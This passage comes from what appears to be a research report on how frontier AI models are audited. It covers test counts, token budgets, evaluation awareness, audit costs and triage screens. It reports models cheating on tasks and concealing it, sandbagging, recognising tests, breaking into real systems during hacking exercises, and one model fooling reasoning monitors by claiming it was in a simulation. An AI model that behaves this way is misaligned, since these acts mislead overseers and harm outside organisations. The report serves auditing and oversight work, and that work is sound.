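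To check the forecasts, the researchers generated up to 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, then compared predictions from small samples with the results from larger ones. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse predictions came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all misuse settings for the most dangerous prompt, 72% did. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

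Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller trial that used full answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model or changes in what users ask, and their largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set. An auditor who uses 1,000 prompts to forecast a billion uses is extrapolating to a deployment a million times the size of the test set, which is a thousand times the largest ratio they tested.

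Importance sampling can estimate some rare risks with far fewer samples. The tester makes an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful answers often, samples from that version, and weights each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates of harm rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, a tester would need about 10,000 samples to expect one harmful answer.

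The estimate can be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely fails in a way that the original sometimes does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. A few answers then receive enormous weights, and the estimate swings widely or collapses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid using a second model by sampling only from the original and repeatedly shifting effort toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. They identify these answers from the model's internal activity, so an auditor with black-box access could not use their method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too low can hide a real fault and one that is too high can send auditors after a false alarm.

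Developers can also test a new model on their records of real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes tests with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers looked at types of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least half after release. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Few types changed that much, so these percentages are based on a small number of cases. The method works least well for agents, because their behavior depends on files and online services that a replay has to imitate.

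Outside evaluators generally cannot use this approach because the conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. An auditor could ask for supervised access to the replays on the developer's premises or at least check the forecasts against what happens after release.

### When a deeper audit pays

More tests, or better ones, are worth paying for when the harm they are likely to prevent exceeds what they cost:

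**probability of a serious fault × gain in detection × loss avoided > extra audit cost + cost of delay**

The gain in detection is the deeper audit's chance of finding the fault minus the shallower audit's chance. The loss avoided is what the developer saves by learning of the fault before release. If the fault is hard to fix, this will be less than the whole loss.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a serious fault, a deeper audit raises the chance of finding it by 30 percentage points, and finding it would avoid a $500 million loss. The deeper audit is then worth 0.02 × 0.30 × $500 million, or $3 million. If the extra work costs $1 million, it pays as long as the delay costs less than $2 million. These numbers are illustrative. Anthropic's auditing agents gained a similar 29 points by pooling their findings in the game described earlier, but that was on a single model with a planted fault.

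Under the detection formula, the benefit of extra tests shrinks quickly. If the 2% and the $500 million stay the same and the fault appears in one test in 1,000, the first 1,000 tests have a 63% chance of finding it and are worth $6.3 million. The second thousand add 23 percentage points, worth $2.3 million, and the third add fewer than nine, worth about $900,000. If each thousand costs $1 million in fees and delay, the auditor should stop after the second. If the fault appeared only once in 100,000 tests, the first thousand would be worth only about $100,000, and the money would be better spent on a different method.

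Kaur sets the number of tests by a similar comparison, between how bad it would be to release an unsafe model and how bad an unnecessary delay would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1%, which is unacceptable, or 0.5%, which is acceptable. The regulator should require 915 clean tests before release. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is still half that, the number rises to 9,204, and at 0.01% it is 92,097. The number also depends heavily on the starting belief, and someone who saw only a 2% chance that the 1% rate was true would need about 140 clean tests instead of 915. A developer and a skeptical outsider can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

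The cost-benefit rule fails for catastrophes because nobody has the data to apply it. Suppose an accident would cost $10 trillion and a deeper audit again raises the chance of detecting the fault by 30 percentage points. The audit is worth $30,000 if the chance of the fault is one in 100 million, $3 million if it is one in a million, and $300 million if it is one in 10,000. An analyst could defend any of these guesses, and the choice determines whether the audit appears to be worth its cost. Some harms, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of political freedom, also have no agreed dollar value.

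An average is also a poor guide when a single loss would be irreversible. A company can absorb a bad release if profits from its other releases cover the damage, but a society cannot offset a disaster it never recovers from. A developer that does this calculation for itself will count only the losses it expects to pay, so a company worth $50 billion has little financial reason to distinguish between causing $50 billion of harm and causing $10 trillion.

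Ordinary testing would not work for the rarest harms, however large the budget. Kaur calculates that if the unacceptable harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000, a clean result on at most 100,000 independent prompts cannot even halve the odds that the model has such a rate. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger test sets and base the safety claim on other evidence. A regulator could set a maximum tolerable risk and refuse release until the developer shows, by whatever means, that the model stays below it.

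## How results depend on the effort put into testing

A model's failure rate depends partly on the tester, although the formulas for counting tests treat it as fixed. A model that can't break into a practice network in an hour may manage it in a day, with better tools, or on the tenth try. An auditor's finding of no dangerous capability therefore reflects both the model and the effort put into testing it, and a determined attacker may try harder than the auditor did.

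### What the effort consists of

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full capability. It depends partly on computing power. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and most tests stop an attempt once it has used a set number of them. Elicitation also depends on the harness (or scaffold), the software that passes information to the model, carries out its commands and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. Testers also choose how many attempts to allow and whether to tell the model when an answer is wrong.

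Further training can bring out abilities that a model refuses to use or conceals. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, training on a single worked example brought out the abilities that the sandbagging models were hiding. Developers have an advantage because they can test versions of their models that weren't trained to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several such versions, and the company based its assessment on the highest score from any version.

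All of this takes expert time, because someone has to notice when a low score comes from the set-up. On one automated test of AI research skills, an experimental harness more than doubled the score that Opus 4.6 got with Anthropic's standard one. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher, partly because none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could do so with the harnesses available then or soon after. Some of those employees thought a powerful enough harness might already bring the model close.

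Under time pressure, Anthropic staff used Opus 4.6 to repair its own tests and analyze the results. Anthropic judged the risk small in this case, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

### Larger computing budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security-testing company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would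 need about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt to reach 60%.

A single attempt cost AISI about $10 on average at the 50-million limit, and every attempt cost less than $60. Repeating many tasks several times adds to the expense, but five attempts at each of 71 tasks would still cost only about $3,550 at that average, far less than the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit.

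As the token budget for testing shrinks, an audit first misses a model's ability to do the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a task a person could finish in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. An auditor can therefore estimate in advance which tasks a budget is too small to test. One of AISI's simulated company networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. An auditor who had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have reported that none of the models could break in.

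The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures the length of the security tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models, this length was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the upward trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

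Outside computer security, the results are mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with more tokens than usual on five well-known tests. The table shows the average gain in percentage points or, for HealthBench, in the test's own points. Where published token limits vary, the table uses the highest.

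| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

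Gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Performance on the two software tests improved little because their usual token limits are already high. When AISI started from one million tokens instead, a tenfold increase raised performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, more tokens made almost no difference at any stage.

AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. That would make small budgets especially misleading in security tests. Budget size may matter less for biology questions, where a model can't run the experiment, but a test of medical conversations is weak evidence about weapons.

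Feedback from the tester can also help a model. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated tries added 25.2 percentage points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they didn't. Someone attacking a network gets this feedback because the attack either works or fails, but a novice following laboratory instructions may not learn of a mistake for weeks. McFadyen and colleagues also scored each attempt by its best answer. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so the score overstates how much they would help a user who couldn't tell the two answers apart.

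*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found that models have trouble choosing among answers. In tests of ten leading models, gains from longer attempts leveled off, and gains from parallel attempts were limited because models often failed to recognize which of their answers was right. AISI used methods that compress a model's earlier work to make room for more, and this study did not, which may explain part of the difference.

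Auditors need a rule for when to stop raising the budget. Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the task, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker gets the most for the money at the lowest point. But an attacker who needs only one success, such as a government with a single important target, might pay far more.

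AISI is working on a stricter rule that requires raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. That point can be hard to reach. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on its simulated networks, the model was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit.

### What GPT-6 Astra could remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules by trial and error, and the score depends on how few moves they need compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarize long sessions.

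The better result also cost less, $18,817 compared with $26,098. The two runs used different settings for how much the model reasons, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% when it had OpenAI's memory features.

OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness ARC Prize was using discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages, as ChatGPT does. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra confirm that memory makes a large difference.

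Readers can easily miss which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

Puzzle games pose no danger, but the same gap could appear in a test of hacking skill. An auditor using the standard harness would then report that the model was moderately capable, even though it succeeded nearly every time for customers.

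### Longer and repeated attempts at open problems

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave five AI models 68 unsolved problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two and the others solved none. Epoch AI then ran the same pre-release version of Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total solved to five. The first run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

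Each solution to the three additional problems cost at least $363, so the original spending limit would have stopped each successful attempt too early. Astra solved two of the three in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt at either would probably have failed even with a higher limit. It solved the original two problems in all ten of Epoch AI's attempts. Another 172 attempts at the other 63 problems produced no solutions.

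Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI developers had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. These solutions show that an outside tester's failure with one model is a poor guide to what a developer can achieve with its own models and budget. They may have come from models other than Astra, so they don't show that Astra could have found them.

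The required answer format can also hide a model's ability. Epoch AI accepted only proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This makes grading reliable but gives the model a second hard task. For a different Erdős problem, people needed 1.2 million lines of Lean to express an 18-page proof. A model might therefore solve a problem but run out of money while writing the proof in Lean.

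Sometimes a model's ability goes unnoticed because nobody has asked it the right question. After OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten major open problems, two models that were already available proved one of the results in ordinary chats, according to a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The people who asked them already knew that an AI system had solved that problem, which made it easier to choose which problem to try.

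### Three scores from the same attempts

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its usual set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

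| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behavior and differ only in how they count cheating. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for a skill the task was not meant to measure. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

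METR nevertheless concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend in AI progress that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of the conclusions.

Scoring rules matter less when cheating is rare. After Anthropic improved its detection of cheating, it marked three more of Opus 4.6's answers on a web-search test wrong, and the score fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%.

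### When a model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hold back abilities that would cause concern. More computing power does not solve this problem, which is called evaluation awareness. The problem also makes quick tests less valuable, because testers have little time to build realistic scenarios or check whether the model recognized them as tests.

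A tester who relied on what Opus 4.6 said unprompted would have concluded that it was less aware of being tested than earlier Claude models, when it was actually better at recognising tests. AISI spent three working days testing whether an early version of the model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no sabotage. The model mentioned that it was in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5, 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 50% for guessing.

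Apollo Research also tested the model for Anthropic. It received an early version on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. The system card gives no deadline, but Anthropic was already correcting the published card on February 6, so Apollo had less than two weeks before publication. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo decided it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

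In the summary it co-wrote, Apollo states that its testing is no evidence for or against the model's alignment. It could truthfully have reported just that it found no egregious misalignment, and many readers would have taken that as good news. The high awareness Apollo saw and AISI's figure of 2.3% come from different tests and possibly different versions of the model, so a rate from one set of tests is a poor guide to the rate in another.

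Models can also respond to who seems to be using them. In a study published by Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities, each conveyed by an email address and a short memory file. A quarter belonged to well-known people in AI, a quarter to invented people with the same employers, and the rest to celebrities and members of the general public. They then asked the models to predict their own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chances on hard questions, grade answers and respond to borderline requests.

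On average, the effects were small. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said when talking with well-known AI figures, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. Some individuals had larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with her than with ordinary users, though the difference was statistically significant for only 16.

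Invented people with AI employers produced smaller changes in the same direction. So an auditor who logs in with a work address from a safety organization may see slightly different behavior than an ordinary customer would. Zhong and colleagues also point out that many alignment tests use invented names and companies, and could miss behavior that appears only with real, important people. The changes they found were not obviously harmful, and much of the evidence comes from models' descriptions of themselves rather than their behavior in long tasks. The researchers don't know why the effect occurs.

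### Disagreement over remedies

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report results as a curve across many computing budgets and to state the rest of the set-up. Other testers keep the set-up fixed to make models easier to compare. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives every model the same problems and budget. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness for a similar reason, although it now also reports results from a second harness. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its products use.

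The right test set-up depends on the claim being tested. A customer choosing between two models needs a fair comparison. But if a developer claims its model cannot help with a serious cyberattack, the auditor should use the strongest set-up a plausible attacker could assemble, which may go well beyond the product's normal settings.

Testing at many budgets is expensive, so AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. A prediction based on older models may be too low, since newer ones gain more from extra tokens. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so auditors cannot assume that a result for one model will hold for the next.

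Evaluators also disagree about how much they can learn from a model's written reasoning. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing what it did, and would probably catch worse. But if later models showed much less misbehavior, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says testers could not determine whether they had before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

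The Transluce results strengthen that worry. Zhong and colleagues found that most newer models mention the user's identity or the test far less often than older ones, although their behavior still changes with the user. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 made such remarks in under 2% of reasoning records. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, mentioning the user's identity in 63%.

Anthropic also tried repeating some tests while suppressing the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness, which requires white-box access. Apollo's approach was to develop better experiments, but it did not have enough time. Repeating a test under several user identities and comparing the results would be simpler, but it would show only the effect of identity.

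Sampling real use avoids invented scenarios. Anthropic examined how Opus 4.6 behaved in pilot use by its staff and by outside users who had agreed to share their data. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations is similar, but the new model may still notice that a conversation is a replay. Auditors who rely on records of live use also find harm only after it has happened, and few pilot users will try to build a weapon or attack a power grid. These records therefore show how a model tends to behave with ordinary users, but an auditor who needs to know the worst it could do still has to try to elicit that behavior in tests.

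## What audits cost and how auditors save money

### Estimates for each level

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit (AAL-1) costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one (AAL-2) costs $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain, and the price of an audit depends on its scope. Automation could lower prices over time, and auditors can spread the cost of their initial equipment and software over many audits. But auditors may want to spend more on computing power where a missed problem would do more harm, which could cancel the savings.

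The estimates give only totals, but most of the money in a limited audit probably goes to staff. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, six of them working for 11 weeks would cost about $317,000, which is already within the range for AAL-1. The $250,000 is an assumption, but the team size and duration each match real METR work. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six people, according to a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that a separate METR investigation, into how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, took 11 weeks.

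### Computing power

Computing can be a small part of an audit's cost, as in AISI's security tests, which averaged $10 per attempt, or a large part, as in Epoch AI's mathematics tests, which cost more than $220,000.

For auditors of the newest models, this cost is rising. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined price records from April 2024 to November 2025 with scores on science, mathematics and software engineering tests. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, but the price of running the best model available rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, because the best models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, a record score costs ten times more. Auditors face the rising price because they have to test whatever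 the developer is about to release, while a company satisfied with last year's performance benefits from the falling one.

A test run that costs $1,000 today would cost $9,000 in two years at the low end of that range and $324,000 at the high end. The range is wide partly because only a few models set records on each test. The average price of running SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, stayed roughly constant across all models, although some models now cost thousands of dollars to run on it. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an extreme case, in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on an early set of ARC puzzles. They left newer tests in which agents work for long periods out of their data, but say these tests are becoming prohibitively expensive. They expect small academic groups to struggle most, especially when a study has to cover many models or several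 tests.

### New tasks and human comparisons

Auditors need new tasks because old ones become too easy for newer models, and published ones may have been in the models' training data. A specialist has to write each task, and someone has to confirm that it can be solved. Auditors then measure its difficulty by paying skilled people to attempt it and recording how long they take.

Timing human experts on tasks gets expensive as the tasks get longer. At an illustrative $150 an hour, hiring three experts to attempt AISI's 20-hour simulated network would cost $9,000. Hiring three for a month-long task (160 working hours) would cost $72,000, and a set of 20 such tasks would cost $1.44 million, more than the starting estimate for an entire AAL-2 audit. Some people will also give up or fail, so the evaluator pays them without learning how long the task takes. Spending more doesn't shorten the wait,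 because each person still needs a month to do a month-long task.

These costs probably help explain why METR has so few very long tasks, which is one reason its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were so uncertain. Adding more short tasks would not have reduced the uncertainty much, because the model could already do most of them. An evaluator can spread the cost of long tasks by using them to test several developers' models, as long as the tasks stay secret.

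### Safe places to test

Evaluators hold things that others want to steal, such as access to unreleased models. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to pay for public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

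The models under test can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how Claude broke into the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises built by another company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access, and it mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, it reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic had contacted two of the organizations when it published this account, and neither had noticed the break-in.

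Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began to look for such cases, and later restarted them under stricter rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out these rules for every organization that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Before testing, evaluators should check that the test system is sealed off and have the model try to escape from it under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed system. They should confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. During the tests, a monitor has to watch everything the model does and, if the model goes out of bounds, alert a person and end the exercise.

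Anthropic does not say what these measures cost. Most of the preparation costs about the same whether an evaluator runs fifty tests or fifty thousand, which puts small research groups at a disadvantage. Mistakes are also expensive. For an independent investigation of the incidents, Anthropic gave METR wide access to its records and staff, initially for eight weeks.

A company can spend heavily on security and still leave test systems unchecked. In April, well before it knew of the incidents, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says that effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

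### Running fewer test items

The simplest way to save money is to use only part of a test. If a model would score 50% on a 1,000-question test, its score on a random 100 of those questions would usually be within about nine percentage points of that. The auditor could therefore tell a strong model from a weak one for a tenth of the cost, but could not tell whether the model was above or below a 55% danger threshold. The auditor loses more precision when measuring rare failures. If a model passes every test, cutting the number of tests from 3,000 to 300 raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, under the rule of three.

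Auditors can predict a model's full score better than with a random sample by choosing the questions that best predicted the full scores of earlier models. This works as long as the same questions are hard for new models. They may not be, since AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks. A developer that learns which questions an auditor always uses could also prepare its model for them. Drawing a new sample for each audit prevents this but makes the results harder to compare.

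Auditors who test agents save the most by dropping the longest tasks, which use by far the most tokens. Dropping the week-long tasks saves nearly the whole computing bill, along with the cost of the human comparisons. But the audit then provides little evidence about whether the model could carry out a long attack by itself, which may be what the reader most wants to know.

### Automated auditors and graders

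AI agents can do audits far more cheaply than people can. Pooling the work of many agents also helps, as it did in Anthropic's auditing game, but agents that all make the same mistake will not correct one another. In its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR questioned how much the company could learn from test scenarios written by AI systems. Anthropic thought generating new scenarios for each run would make it hard for the model to undermine the tests. METR expected the model to recognize many of them as artificial anyway, in which case generating more would add little.

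Agents may also fail to look for a problem that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal the behavior it saw in the hacking incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave the model mixed signs of whether it was in a simulation. Anthropic built one after the incidents and reported in September that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. The test costs little to run compared with the harm it might have prevented, but someone had to think of it first.

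AI graders save the time that people would spend reading answers. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 would overlook bad behavior by another copy of itself, and mostly used Claude Opus 4.5, the model's immediate predecessor, to grade the results. Models this similar may miss the same problems. METR recommended using several different models for important reviews and having people check their judgments. Automated reviews can also be incomplete. When Anthropic used one to look for training tasks that rewarded seeking power, it failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and staff had to give those a basic check by hand.

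A model's written reasoning can also mislead a grader. Anthropic tested new monitors on records of the hacking incidents. Those that read the models' reasoning caught every case except the one involving Mythos 5. That model kept writing that it was in a simulation, so the monitors classified the harm as not real. Other monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, caught such behavior reliably.

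An auditor can measure a grader's mistakes by having people reread a random sample of its work. If they check 300 answers that the grader passed as harmless and find no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of passed answers that are harmful. A set of 10,000 passed answers could still contain about 100 harmful ones.

### Reviewing the developer's evidence

Auditors can avoid most testing costs by examining the developer's evidence instead of producing their own. A small METR team reviewed the Opus 4.6 report this way in three weeks. Anthropic shared a draft on February 11, 2026, and METR asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points. METR sent its comments on February 25, Anthropic revised the report, and METR completed an updated review on March 4.

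METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of Opus 4.6's misaligned actions leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it had two major objections to the reasoning. The model might have behaved well because it recognized the tests, and Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do by itself. METR was therefore uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. The exchange also improved the report, since Anthropic's revisions settled two significant objections and six minor ones.

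Careful reading was enough to find one of the weaknesses. Anthropic's report relied on its survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. But the model's system card showed that five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. It recommended replacing the survey with more rigorous tests, which it believed were still feasible.

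Auditors cannot find every mistake in how a developer ran its tests by reading alone. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable of such sabotage than the reported results suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. Finding such errors would have required rerunning the experiments.

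METR also drew on tests it had already paid for. On its own software tasks, it had found five cheating attempts by Opus 4.5 and 19 by Opus 4.6, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. These results were one reason it suspected that Anthropic's tests had missed other misbehavior. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who reviews a model before release does not have that evidence.

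Reviews of this kind vary greatly in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more material from an 11-week investigation, including interviews with researchers and test scores for unreleased models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the two reviews covered different risks, we can't tell from comparing them how much the extra access helped.

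Readers found the deeper work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's report on the investigation. He said that publishing the causes of the speedup would have shown others how to go faster.

### A cheap screen before a deep audit

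In triage, auditors give every system a cheap test, called a screen, and do deep audits only on those it flags. Suppose five out of 100 systems are dangerous. The screen costs $20,000 per system and flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the safe ones. Screening all 100 costs $2 million. On average it flags 4.5 dangerous systems and 9.5 safe ones, and 14 deep audits at $1 million each cost $14 million. The total is $16 million, compared with $100 million for auditing every system in depth. However, the screen misses 10% of the dangerous systems, and these get no deep audit.

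The table compares this with other screens at the same price. It assumes that a deep audit always finds the danger, which is generous.

| Approach | Deep audits | Total cost | Dangerous systems missed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep audit of every system | 100 | $100 million | 0 |
| Screen flags 90% of dangerous and 10% of safe systems | 14 | $16 million | 0.5 |
| More cautious screen flags 98% and 30% | 33.4 | $35.4 million | 0.1 |
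| Models fool the screen, which flags 40% and 10% | 11.5 | $13.5 million | 3 |

The best choice depends on how much harm a missed system would do. The more cautious screen costs $19.4 million more than the first and finds another 0.4 dangerous systems, or $48.5 million for each one found. Auditing every system in depth would find the last 0.1, at $646 million for each one found. If each missed system caused a loss of $500 million, the more cautious screen would be the best of the three. If the loss were $10 trillion, auditing everything would easily be worth the money.

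The last row is the most worrying because a screen that models can fool leads to fewer deep audits, so it looks cheapest while missing three of the five dangerous systems. This could easily happen in practice. A $20,000 screen would probably rely on black-box tests with little elicitation, and a model that recognizes tests or hides its abilities might pass them. Auditors can reduce this risk by also flagging systems for other reasons, such as a large increase in training, wide permissions inside the company or a recent incident.

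Anthropic used triage when it scanned 481 million transcripts for hacking incidents. It first screened them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that were flagged. A quicker search in July had missed one of the four known incidents because it did not cover a group of transcripts from tests with internet access. A screen would similarly miss a system that a developer left off the list it gave the auditor.

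The second stage can also fail. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's automated checks were flagging faulty training tasks faster than its staff could handle them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. In the worked example, about two-thirds of the deep audits would find nothing wrong, so auditors might also start to expect false alarms.

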